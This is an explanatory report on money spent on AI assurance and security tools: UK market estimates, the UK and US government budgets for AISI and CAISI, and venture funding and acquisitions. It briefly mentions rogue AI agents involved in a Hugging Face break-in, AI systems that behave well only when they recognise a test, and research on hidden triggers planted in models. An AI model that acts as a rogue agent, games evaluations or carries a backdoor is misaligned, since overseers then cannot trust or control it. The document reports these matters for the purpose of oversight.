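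The £1.01 billion is gross value added, the value of what firms produce minus what they pay other firms for goods and services. This measure avoids some double counting. In the hospital example, the supplier would record $70,000 after subtracting the $30,000 it paid for the guard model. But value added is much smaller than revenue. In the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, AI companies had revenue of £23.9 billion and value added of £11.8 billion. If the same ratio held for assurance, £1.01 billion of value added would mean about £2 billion of revenue.

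Official statistics have no category for AI assurance, so researchers first have to find the firms. For an earlier project, *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*, Frontier Economics used web-crawling software to collect data on how more than 2 million businesses describe their services. Perspective Economics' *AI and Software Cyber Security Market Analysis*, which DSIT commissioned to count the firms that secure AI systems, explains each step of a similar search.

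Perspective Economics began with about 2,200 cybersecurity firms and 3,700 AI firms from existing government datasets, and found 144 firms in both. It then built a list of 2,537 companies, partly by searching the web and business databases, and cut it to 303 that might offer AI security. It used language models to help analyse their web pages for clear evidence of products that protect AI systems. Sixty-six firms qualified, 14 of which worked only on AI security. Perspective Economics calls the method experimental and says the results are informative only. Firms may not have sold any of the products they advertise on their websites.

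The same research found 960 firms in software security, including the 66. Adding the two numbers gives 1,026, which counts those 66 firms twice.

The total depends more on how much of each firm's work researchers count than on which firms they find. Only 84 of DSIT's 524 firms specialise in assurance. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 in-house adopters, which use AI themselves. Frontier Economics describes the £1.01 billion as the contribution of assurance activities, so it should include only part of the other firms' work.

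Specialists account for £0.36 billion of the total, and firms that mostly do other things account for the remaining £0.65 billion or so, nearly two-thirds. If the true assurance share of those firms' work were half what Frontier Economics assumed, the total would fall to about £0.69 billion, and if it were twice as high, the total would rise to about £1.66 billion. Such shares are hard to check from outside because developers don't bill anyone for testing their own models. The study also leaves out universities and non-profits, including those that maintain free testing software.

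DSIT presents the rise in specialist assurance firms, from 17 in a 2023 study of the whole AI sector to 84 in a later study of assurance, as a sign of rapid growth. Some of the rise may only reflect a more thorough search, since the later study looked specifically for assurance.

The study's best-known number is its forecast that the market will reach £6.53 billion by 2035. In his foreword, the minister says the market could pass that level "if action is taken". But Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* presents the figure as the result if growth continues at roughly the rate of the past five years, even if many of the current barriers remain. On that reading, the forecast assumes little extra help, so it doesn't measure what government support would add. It also requires growth of about 18.5% a year for 11 years, which is a long time to extend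 a five-year trend in a young market.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a higher forecast, over £18.8 billion by 2035, if the UK removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. It starts from the same 2024 estimate, so nearly all of the increase comes from assuming faster growth, about 30% a year. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* still used the 2024 estimate, which suggests that nobody had published a newer one.

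The Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* separately gives a figure for the UK similar to the government's, but for 2030, five years earlier. It also puts the worldwide market at $276 billion, which Karner and colleagues repeat alongside the government's £1.01 billion and £18.8 billion. The $276 billion is more than Gartner expects the world to spend on all information security in 2026. AI assurance would have to be defined very broadly to reach that size by 2030.

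Differences in scope also make some estimates look incompatible. The estimate of £1.01 billion for the UK in 2024 is more than three times IMARC Group's worldwide figure for AI governance in 2025, at any recent exchange rate. Both could be roughly right, because the UK study includes consulting, training and the assurance work of AI developers, most of which IMARC Group probably doesn't count.

### What a model credit is worth

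Counting model credits at list price overstates what the developer gives up, unless recipients use all the credits and would otherwise have bought the same amount at full price.

A developer announces $10 million in credits for 100 hospitals, or $100,000 each. The hospitals use 60% of the credits before they expire. A large customer would normally get a 30% discount on that much use, and the developer's computing costs are 40% of list price. Without the programme, the hospitals would have bought $1.5 million of access at list price.

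| Way of valuing the programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Credits announced | $10 million |
| Credits used, at list price | $6 million |
| The same use at a large customer's price | $4.2 million |
| Developer's cost of serving that use | $2.4 million |
| Developer's cost including lost sales | $3.3 million |
| Cash the hospitals saved | $1.5 million |

The developer's full cost is $3.3 million, made up of $1.5 million in lost sales and $1.8 million spent serving the extra $4.5 million of use. This leaves out the cost of serving the first $1.5 million of use, which the developer would have paid anyway. If the developer is short of computing power, the full cost is higher, because each free query may displace one that a customer would have paid for.

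The last row is the most cautious figure to compare with a cash grant, because it counts only money the hospitals can now spend on something else. The hospitals also benefit from the extra use, but if they could have afforded it and chose not to buy it, it is worth less to them than list price. The sums that OpenAI and Anthropic announced for Daybreak and Glasswing belong in the first row. Calculating the other rows for those programs would require figures on use, discounts and computing costs, which developers seldom publish.

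### Rules for comparing two figures

Most misleading comparisons of spending on AI risk tools break at least one of these rules.

1. Check which products each figure covers, and how much of a mixed product or company it includes. Keep securing AI apart from AI for defence.
2. Compare revenue with revenue, or value added with value added. Investment is a third measure, and so is the price of an acquisition.
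3. Use the same year and currency, and divide a multi-year sum by the number of years before comparing it with an annual budget. A forecast for the current year is still a forecast.
4. Check the place. Value added measures what firms produce in a country, including exports. Spending measures what buyers there purchase, including imports.
5. Compare money at the same stage, so that a pledge isn't set against a disbursement. List model credits separately, and say how the source values them.
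6. Before adding two figures, find out whether one contains the other, or whether the same payment appears in both.
7. To measure growth, use one publisher's figures with an unchanged definition. IMARC Group's estimate for 2024 was $258 million, and comparing it with Global Info Research's for 2025 would give growth of about 2,600% in one year.

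## What governments spend

The UK government announced at least £455 million for AI security and biosecurity in its October 2026 Budget. The United States has given CAISI, the agency that tests its most advanced models, about $10 million a year since 2024. The British total combines several pledges, most of which don't state how many years they cover, so it can't be compared directly with the annual US appropriation.

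### AISI's budget since 2023

AISI began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team inside government with an initial £100 million. That November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute and promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the work still needed that much.

The next large sum came in the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and their capital budgets, which pay for things like buildings and equipment, up to 2029–30. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, £240 million of the settlement for AISI's parent department, DSIT, was for AISI. That would be £80 million a year if spread evenly over the three years from April 2026, or £60 million a year over four.

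The £240 million was 12% of the £2 billion that the review set aside for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Much of the rest had other purposes, such as a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI companies. Counting the whole £2 billion as spending on AI risk would overstate that spending about eightfold.

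The extra £120 million in the 2026 Budget increases AISI's settlement by half. If the new money covers the same years as the settlement, AISI will have between £90 million and £120 million a year.

A larger budget doesn't guarantee AISI access to the models it wants to test. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from using certain frontier models. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had resumed testing such models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

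### The Budget of 28 October 2026, line by line

HM Treasury announced most of the figures four days before the Budget. The £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit was in the Budget itself, according to Professional Security (2026).

| Line | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m extra | Testing new AI systems, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | AI that detects and tracks biological threats |
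| Rest of the National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £65m | Stronger biosurveillance, and medical countermeasures for priority pathogens |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund for British firms |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
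| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents |

HM Treasury's announcement gives a period for only one item in the wider AI package, £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and growth. The announcement also promises £10 million a year for understanding how AI will change work. This is more than the £7.7 million a year that the institute's £23 million works out to, so it probably includes money the institute already had. Readers can't compare the other items with an annual budget without knowing how many years they cover. The NERV Centre's £70 million, for example, would be a large sum if spent in one year but a modest one if spread over five.

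The Cyber Shield money is for a first phase, and the Treasury has not said what a second would cost. Some of it will pay for planning a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The sandbox would help infrastructure operators, public bodies and companies use AI agents in their defences. The NERV Centre will belong to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity.

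The agent unit has the smallest budget of the six and perhaps the hardest job, since it can only respond to incidents it hears about. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had weeks of warnings about its own agents but did not recognise how serious they were. Narayan has promised amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, and the unit will probably need them.

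James Mackay, whose company MetaCompliance sells security training, told Professional Security that nobody yet knows when the new cyber tools will be ready or how far they will act without human oversight. His company would benefit from more spending on training, but the objection is fair, because an agent that patches a hospital's servers by itself could also take them offline.

### Why the totals differ

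People cite three totals for the package, each correct for what it includes. The chief executive of techUK, a trade association, called it a "£600m+" package when the Treasury announced it. After the Budget, techUK counted "£700m+", of which "£415m+" was for security.

| Reported total | What it includes | Sum of the lines |
|---|---|---|
| £415m+ | AISI, biosecurity, the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre | £415m |
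| £600m+ | The £415m, plus £138m for British AI companies, procurement and chip design, and £68m for local partnerships, a prize and the AI Economics Institute | £621m |
| £700m+ | The £621m, plus a £60m AI Pathfinder Fund for work across government and another £20m for research procurement | £701m |

None of the three includes the £40 million for the agent unit, which brings the security lines to £455 million. The Budget also included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, but it isn't clear how this relates to the other lines. The Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre may make up most of it, since together they cost £130 million. It can't also include the agent unit, which would bring the total to £170 million. Adding the full £154 million would raise the security total to £609 million, but risks counting £130 million twice.

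Only part of the £455 million pays for AI risk tools. The £65 million for biosurveillance and medical countermeasures is mostly ordinary public health spending. Of the remaining £390 million, £160 million goes to AISI and the agent unit, which deal with AI systems themselves, and £230 million pays for using AI against outside threats. Some of the £80 million for research procurement will also go to AI security and assurance, but that money must cover health and care too, and the Treasury did not say how it will be divided.

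techUK regards the AI security and cyber money as new, whereas it says the Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology. It had lobbied for a larger AISI budget, so it was likely to welcome this one, but it also listed what was missing. The government's roadmap for AI assurance got no funding line of its own, although techUK is one of the organisations due to deliver it.

### Pooling public and company money

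AISI also raises money from companies whose models it tests. Its Alignment Project funds outside research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The project's funding grew from £15 million at its start in July 2025 to over £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft also pledged money, and other supporters include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian research institute CIFAR and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

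Successful applicants receive a grant, access to computing, and mentoring from AISI's scientists. AISI awarded the first grants on 20 February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant would be about £450,000 if these projects received the whole funding pool, but it may be lower because a second round was due to open that summer and may have drawn on the same money. The grants could still be much larger than those from AISI's Challenge Fund, which are capped at £200,000.

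Pooling lets AISI support more research than its own budget would allow, and it gives academics company money without a contract with the company. It also creates a possible conflict of interest, because OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the pool and AISI might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about a major donor. AISI reduces that risk by running the project itself and taking advice from a board of mostly academics, though the board also includes a Google DeepMind scientist.

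The £27 million also overlaps with the budgets of two other British public bodies that support the project, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

ARIA, which funds high-risk research, also has its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which launched with £59 million and aims to replace some testing with mathematical proof. For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, for example, researchers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen, such as a line carrying more power than it can bear. The AI then proposes a control plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification. A much simpler program checks the proof, and the operator rejects any plan without a valid proof.

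A valid proof covers every situation in the mathematical model, whereas tests sample only some. This would remove the problem of an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But the proof does not cover anything the model leaves out, such as a failed sensor or a worker who closes the wrong switch. Proofs suit electricity grids because engineers understand the physics of grids well. A specification for a chatbot would be much harder to write, because nobody can list in mathematical terms every reply that might hurt someone.

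### CAISI and the US Congress

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ quotes the text that accompanied the 2026 law, which sets aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Up to $10 million of that is for expanding the work through CAISI, so the $10 million is strictly a ceiling. NIST's budget presentation uses a starting figure of $11 million.

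In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed.

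| Annual sum for CAISI | Where it comes from | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10m | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Appropriation |
| $20m | Obernolte's bill, for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Proposed authorisation |
| $28m | White House request for fiscal 2027 | Request to Congress |
| $100m | Obernolte's amendment | Withdrawn |

An authorisation gives Congress permission to fund something, usually up to a stated amount, but provides no money. Even if Obernolte's bill became law, CAISI would need an appropriation every year.

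The White House wants CAISI to lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cyber risks. Its request would fund this work but cut the rest of NIST, lowering funding for laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Even if CAISI gained $17 million, its work could suffer, because it relies on NIST's other scientists for work on measurement and cybersecurity. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House's bill would give NIST's research $725 million, or $119 million less than in 2026. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House had urged the committee's leaders to fund NIST's AI work fully.

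The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, shows $1.1 billion for NIST and lists AI among the fields the money supports, but has no separate figure for CAISI. NIST received $1.85 billion in 2026, though the summary doesn't show whether the two totals cover the same accounts.

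None of this was law by mid-November. Congress had passed no regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The government was running on a stopgap law that mostly kept spending at 2026 levels and was due to expire on 11 December. Until Congress agrees on new funding, CAISI can expect to keep spending about $10 million a year. At recent exchange rates, AISI's 2025 settlement alone gives it roughly eight to ten times as much.

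The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because NIST does some of the work that AISI does in Britain. NIST's $55 million for AI includes research on how to measure AI systems, and its staff built the Dioptra test platform. But CAISI is responsible for examining the most advanced models. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports that Congress also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities.

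### Defence research and the civilian cyber agency

American defence and intelligence agencies pay for AI risk tools through research programmes that don't appear in CAISI's budget. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes for its AI Cyber Challenge, nearly three times CAISI's annual funding. An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, produced open-source software for testing whether small changes to an image or sound can fool a model. Another DARPA programme, SABER, is meant to give the military a team that attacks its own AI-enabled systems to find weaknesses. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI on detecting hidden triggers planted in a model during training.

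These programmes are small parts of a defence budget in which "AI" also refers to many other things. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations* reports that the administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That request is 4,600 times CAISI's annual budget, but it is for running AI rather than managing its risks.

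The White House's fiscal 2027 request would also cut $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. CISA helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend themselves. Cybersecurity spending across all civilian agencies would fall much less, from about $12.5 billion to $12.2 billion, so other agencies would presumably spend more.

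CISA serves the small utilities and local governments that OpenAI's Daybreak offers are meant to reach. In 2025, it ended its funding for MS-ISAC, OpenAI's partner in a Daybreak pilot, and model credits can't replace that money.

Congress may not agree to the cut. In January 2026 it largely rejected the deep cuts the White House had proposed for NIST and the science agencies. The Senate committee released its bill for the Department of Homeland Security, which funds CISA, on the same day as its bill covering NIST.

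### Other governments

Other governments' figures are harder to compare. Several of the sums below date from the institution's launch, and later budgets may differ. "No comparable figure" means that data is missing, not that a government spends nothing.

| Government and body | Money | Purpose | Tools built |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | £240m in the 2025 Spending Review, with £120m more pledged in 2026 | Testing advanced models, research | Inspect and other open-source testing software |
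| US: CAISI | Up to $10m a year, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Testing advanced models, standards | Model evaluations; its parent, NIST, built Dioptra |
| EU: AI Office | No comparable total; a 2025 tender of about €9m for help with testing | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | The tender covers evaluations for several severe risks and software for testing agents |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years, announced in 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI | Mainly research, partly through CIFAR |
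| Japan: AI Safety Institute | No comparable figure | Evaluation methods and standards | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | No comparable figure | Evaluation and research | Mainly test methods |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre, the national AI safety institute since 2024 | S$50m, announced in 2022 for the centre as a whole | Research on trustworthy technology, including AI | Project Moonshot comes from the separate AI Verify Foundation |
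| China: AI Safety and Development Association | No comparable figure | Linking existing laboratories and universities | Test suites from state-backed laboratories |

Canada's C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, so its institute has roughly the same budget as CAISI. Singapore's sum predates its safety institute and covers research on privacy and other subjects, so it overstates what the country set aside for AI risk. But it leaves out the AI Verify Foundation, which makes Singapore's best-known testing software.

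The gaps for Japan and South Korea are partly because each institute is part of a larger public body, which may pay for staff, offices and computers from its general budget without listing the institute's share separately. China's spending is even harder to count because its association, formed in 2025, is a network of institutions with their own budgets. The government can also fund AI safety work through university grants and state laboratories without labelling it as AI safety.

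The size of the EU's small tender doesn't show how much testing takes place there. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to do their own evaluations, so companies bear much of the cost. The AI Office still needs enough expertise and software of its own to judge whether companies did those evaluations properly.

### How public money becomes a tool

Governments build tools in-house, fund them through grants and prizes, or buy them from companies. The choice affects who owns a tool and who maintains it.

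In-house work can produce quick results where the government controls the systems. At hackathons held by Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, staff used frontier models to search public sector software and found over 400 flaws that the government then fixed. Narayan also said that the government's vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If attackers need one day to turn a published flaw into an attack, this cuts the period of exposure from 49 days to seven.

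AISI's free testing framework, Inspect, is the best example of an in-house tool that others adopted. Public money suits software like this because a business would struggle to charge for something that works best when everyone shares it.

Grants can fund people whom a government could never hire, such as professors who want to keep their jobs. They also let researchers pursue ideas that officials wouldn't have thought of. However, they usually produce a paper and some experimental code, and there is rarely money to fix the code once a two-year grant ends.

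A prize rewards a result, whatever the method, so the sponsor doesn't have to predict which approach will win. However, entrants have to spend money before they know whether they will earn any. DARPA dealt with this in its AI Cyber Challenge by paying in stages. It gave seven small companies $1 million each to enter, then $2 million to each of seven semi-final winners, and finally a total of $8.5 million to the top three teams. Only 29% of the prize money depended on the final ranking. Britain's £15 million AI Challenge Prize will start with health problems, so it doesn't count as spending on AI risk.

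Governments can act as customers through procurement. Under the UK's R&D procurement scheme, public bodies set out a problem and pay companies to develop a solution. Suppose a health service wants software that stops AI agents from opening the wrong patient's record. It might pay five firms £100,000 each for a design, then pay the best two £500,000 each for a working version. It would spend £1.5 million before buying any licences, and would learn which design worked on real records. A successful start-up could show other hospitals that its product had passed a serious trial.

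techUK argues that the design of government contracts itself keeps smaller firms out. If a contract demands three years of accounts and heavy insurance, a two-year-old company with the best product can't bid. techUK represents companies that would gain from easier terms, but the complaint matters for this field in particular, because many of the firms that specialise in AI risk are young.

### Hiring

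All four routes need people in government who understand AI well enough to build a tool, or to recognise a good one. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the House science committee in July that such people are hard to recruit because companies pay them far more. He wants experts to join CAISI for limited "tours of duty". Some might accept a pay cut for two years but not permanently. But a tester who leaves after two years takes a lot of knowledge with them, and may go to work for a company whose models they tested.

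Anthropic paid the human researchers in its experiment on repairing models $150 an hour, or about $300,000 for a full working year. At that rate, CAISI's whole $10 million budget would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The $28 million that the White House requested would pay for about 93. CAISI could employ more people at ordinary government salaries, if enough good candidates would accept them.

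More money might not be enough, because Obernolte's bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. He proposed an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it too, because he couldn't yet say what the right number was.

The NCSC will open an AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester to train the next generation of British government experts, though HM Treasury's announcement gives no budget for it. Training takes years, and in the meantime AISI, the NERV Centre, the Cyber Shield, the Biosecurity Lab and the agent unit will all be recruiting, sometimes for the same people.

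## What venture investors and security companies spend

Zenity, which sells software for controlling AI agents, raised $125 million in August 2026. This is more than twelve times what CAISI receives in a year, although Zenity will probably spend it over several years. Several start-ups in the same business raised similar sums that year, and larger security companies spent more than $3 billion buying other start-ups.

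### From seed round to sale

A start-up normally sells shares in several rounds. The seed round pays for a first version of the product, the Series A pays for finding customers, and later rounds, lettered B, C and so on, pay for growth. In the first half of 2026, the median size was $7.6 million for seed and Series A rounds together, $27.5 million for Series B and $100 million for anything later, according to the *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) from Momentum Cyber, an investment bank that advises security companies.

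Zenity raised $16.5 million in its Series A in 2023, $38 million in its Series B in 2024, and $125 million in its Series C, according to Verdict's *Zenity secures $125m Series C funding for AI agent governance*.

Investors expect to lose money on most start-ups, so they need a few very large successes. Suppose a fund pays $5 million for 20% of a start-up. The start-up then raises two more rounds, each time issuing new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company, so the fund's stake shrinks to 12.8%. If a larger company later buys the start-up for $1 billion, the fund receives $128 million, about 26 times what it paid. But if the fund made 20 such investments and the other 19 returned nothing, it has turned $100 million into $128 million, a return of about 3% a year over eight years.

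A venture fund has little reason to back a useful tool that could never earn more than a few million dollars a year. Investors like security partly because demand is steady. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, finds that security spending has grown about three times as fast as the world economy over the past 20 years.

Start-ups also have to show sales early. According to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026), the investment firm DataTribe says a strong Series A candidate has about $3 million in annual recurring revenue (subscription income the company expects to repeat), up from a rule of thumb of $1 million a few years ago. A team with a promising safety method but no customers would find the higher figure hard to meet.

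Investors usually get their money back when a larger company buys the start-up, or more rarely when it lists on a stock exchange. Oasis Security, founded in 2022, manages the passwords and other credentials that software and AI agents use to reach company data. It had raised $195 million, including $120 million in March 2026, before the data-security company Cyera agreed in July to buy it for $1 billion. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know About Cyera’s Deal To Acquire Oasis Security* that Cyera had confirmed the price to CRN.

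CTech's *Cyber unicorn Cyera acquires Oasis Security in $1 billion deal* estimates that Cyera paid about $700 million of the price in cash and the rest in its own shares. Cyera had raised $600 million from investors the month before, and probably used some of it to pay Oasis's shareholders. Adding Cyera's funding round to the price of Oasis may therefore count the same dollars twice. Sequoia Capital's *Cyera and Oasis* shows that the venture firm had invested in both companies.

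The shares are worth what the deal assumed only if Cyera is worth $12 billion, the valuation at which investors bought in June. Sacra, a research firm, cites an estimate that this was roughly 80 times Cyera's recurring revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million a year. If the market eventually values Cyera at ten times its revenue, the company will need $1.2 billion a year to keep that valuation. At 50% annual growth, that would take about five years.

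Many start-ups sell themselves because their customers want fewer suppliers. In a survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 93% of security leaders preferred new tools that come as part of a broader platform. BCG, a consultancy, reports that heads of security would rather buy security products with built-in AI from AI developers, followed by established security platforms, with start-ups far behind.

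AI developers could also replace some start-ups. When Anthropic launched a tool that scans code and suggests fixes, shares in two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, fell more than 10% within days. Investors quoted in Newcomer's *Venture Investors See Big Promise in AI-Native Cybersecurity Startups* thought the market had overreacted. They saw a real threat to companies that test code, but much less of one to companies that verify identities.

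### Counting the deals

AI security companies accounted for close to a quarter of US cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter of 2026, according to DataTribe's classification of PitchBook data, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). All but one of those companies aimed to secure agents. AI security's share rose to more than a third in the third quarter. The total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly in both quarters, while seed deals across all industries reached their highest level in about three years.

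DataTribe invests in young security companies itself, so it benefits when others think the field is growing. The numbers are also small. Help Net Security's *Cyber valuations climb as capital concentrates, AI security expands* describes a DataTribe comparison of 98 cybersecurity start-ups that raised seed rounds in 2025. If that is roughly the full year's total, there are about 25 deals in a typical three months, and the rise from a quarter to a third means two or three more start-ups.

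Worldwide funding figures cover all of cybersecurity. Pinpoint Search Group, a recruitment firm that tracks funding, counted $12.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to JNS's *Made in Israel* (2026). That is nearly as much as the $13.97 billion that the firm's *Billions Back in Play* (2026) reported for all of 2025. The third quarter of 2026 brought in $5.26 billion, the most since 2022.

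Three other organisations, which count differently, published these figures for the third quarter of 2025. PitchBook's come from Crowdfund Insider's *Cybersecurity Venture Capital Activity Declined Sharply in Q3 2025* (2025).

| Organisation | Funding rounds | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint Search Group, recruitment firm | 95 | $2.95 billion |
| PitchBook, data company | 158 | $2.6 billion |
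| Houlihan Lokey, investment bank | 242 | $3.3 billion |

The totals differ by about 25%, but Houlihan Lokey counted two and a half times as many rounds as Pinpoint, probably because small rounds are easy to miss and add little money. PitchBook found more rounds than Pinpoint but less money, so it may not have counted some large deals as venture capital. PitchBook called the quarter a multi-year low, while Pinpoint reported a 37% rise from the year before.

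Acquisition counts differ even more. For the first quarter of 2026, Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Financing Surges 33% Year-Over-Year to $3.8B in Q1 2026* (2026) reports 108 acquisitions, while Pinpoint Search Group's *Cybersecurity Funding Surges to $4.62B in Q1 2026* (2026) reports 31. The gap is only partly explained by Momentum Cyber's inclusion of firms that sell services such as consulting, which made up 82 of its 219 acquisitions in the first half of the year.

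The label "AI security" is broad. Momentum Cyber classes 40% of the $7.5 billion that security companies raised in the first half of 2026, or about $3 billion, as AI security. Cyera raised a third of that, about $1 billion. Another $565 million went to Kai, Tenex and Armadin, which use AI to defend ordinary systems or test them by attacking them, so their tools are AI for defence. Without those four companies, about $1.4 billion remains, and some of that may be AI for defence too.

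### The largest deals

The two tables below list some of the largest deals of 2025 and 2026 that involve AI risk tools, or that buyers and investors justified by citing AI. They leave out Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz and Palo Alto Networks' $25 billion purchase of CyberArk, because Wiz and CyberArk mainly sold ordinary security products. Palo Alto Networks did say that AI agents were a reason to buy CyberArk, and counting that deal as AI security would make the total several times larger.

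| Announced | Buyer | Target | Price | What the target's tool does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650m–$700m (press reports) | Scans AI models for flaws and tests them with attacks |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260m | Screens prompts and replies |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180m | Red-teams models and blocks harmful inputs and outputs |
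| December 2025 | ServiceNow | Veza | About $1bn (press reports) | Maps which people, programs and agents can reach which data |
| January 2026 | CrowdStrike | SGNL | $740m | Grants and withdraws access as circumstances change |
| February 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | $400m | Protects computers on which agents run |
| February 2026 | Varonis | AllTrue.ai | $126m | Helps companies track and govern their AI systems |
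| May 2026 | Cisco | Astrix | $400m | Manages agents' and machines' credentials |
| May 2026 | Akamai | LayerX | $205m | Controls employees' use of AI in the browser |
| June 2026 | 1Password | Apono | $300m | Gives people and agents temporary access when they need it |
| June 2026 | SailPoint | Entro | $200m | Manages agents' and machines' credentials |
| July 2026 | Cyera | Oasis Security | $1bn | Manages agents' and machines' credentials |

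Dina (2026), in *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents*, calls the Oasis purchase the biggest AI-agent-security deal yet, though Veza may have cost about as much. Five of the eight purchases in 2026 were of tools that control credentials and access, and these made up nearly four-fifths of the total price. Three of the four purchases in 2025 were of companies that test or filter models. Twelve deals are too few to establish a trend, but the change fits the spread of agents, which text filters monitor poorly.

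Prices in this table and in other lists can overlap. Varonis bought AllTrue.ai in February, and in October Proofpoint agreed to buy Varonis for about $6.3 billion, a price that includes AllTrue.ai.

| Company | Date | Sum raised | What it sells | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyera | June 2025 to September 2026, in four rounds | $540m, $400m, $600m, $400m | Finds sensitive data and controls who and what can reach it | Mixed |
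| Island | Third quarter of 2026 | $400m | A business browser that limits what employees and AI systems can do | Mixed |
| Dream | June 2026 | $260m | AI cyber-defence for governments and infrastructure | AI for defence |
| Tenex | March 2026 | $250m | AI agents that run security operations, with people making the decisions | AI for defence |
| Armadin | March 2026 | $190m | AI that looks for weaknesses as an attacker would | AI for defence |
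| Zenity | August 2026 | $125m | Allows, changes or blocks an agent's action before it happens | Securing AI |
| Oasis Security | March 2026 | $120m | Manages agents' and machines' credentials | Securing AI |
| Onyx Security | July 2026 | $113m | Follows agents' reasoning and stops harmful actions | Securing AI |
| Neo | July 2026 | $100m | Finds AI agents that a company has abandoned | Securing AI |

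The venture firm Norwest led Zenity's $125 million round, which Gordon (2026), in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million round to police AI agents*, links to a rush by Asian companies to deploy agents. SoftBank, one of the investors, is also a Zenity customer, so it has some evidence of its own about whether the product works. Cyera's most recent funding came from Goldman Sachs, according to Whiting (2026) in *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026*.

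Onyx raised its $113 million four months after it emerged from secrecy with $40 million in funding. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Onyx Security raises $113m* (2026) says the company will spend the new money on training its own models and on sales and marketing in the US and elsewhere. Zenity also plans to expand abroad. The Trident Radar, a recruiter's newsletter, reported that demand for sales staff surged after funding rounds in 2025. The amount a company raises therefore overstates what it will spend on improving its tool, perhaps by a lot.

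A few companies receive much of the money. Cyera's three rounds in 2026 equal about 11% of Pinpoint's worldwide total for cybersecurity. In the first quarter, the total value of cybersecurity venture deals was 23.2% higher than a year earlier, but the number of deals was 23.6% lower, according to PitchBook's *2026年一季度网络安全风险投资趋势* (2026). The average deal was therefore about 60% larger.

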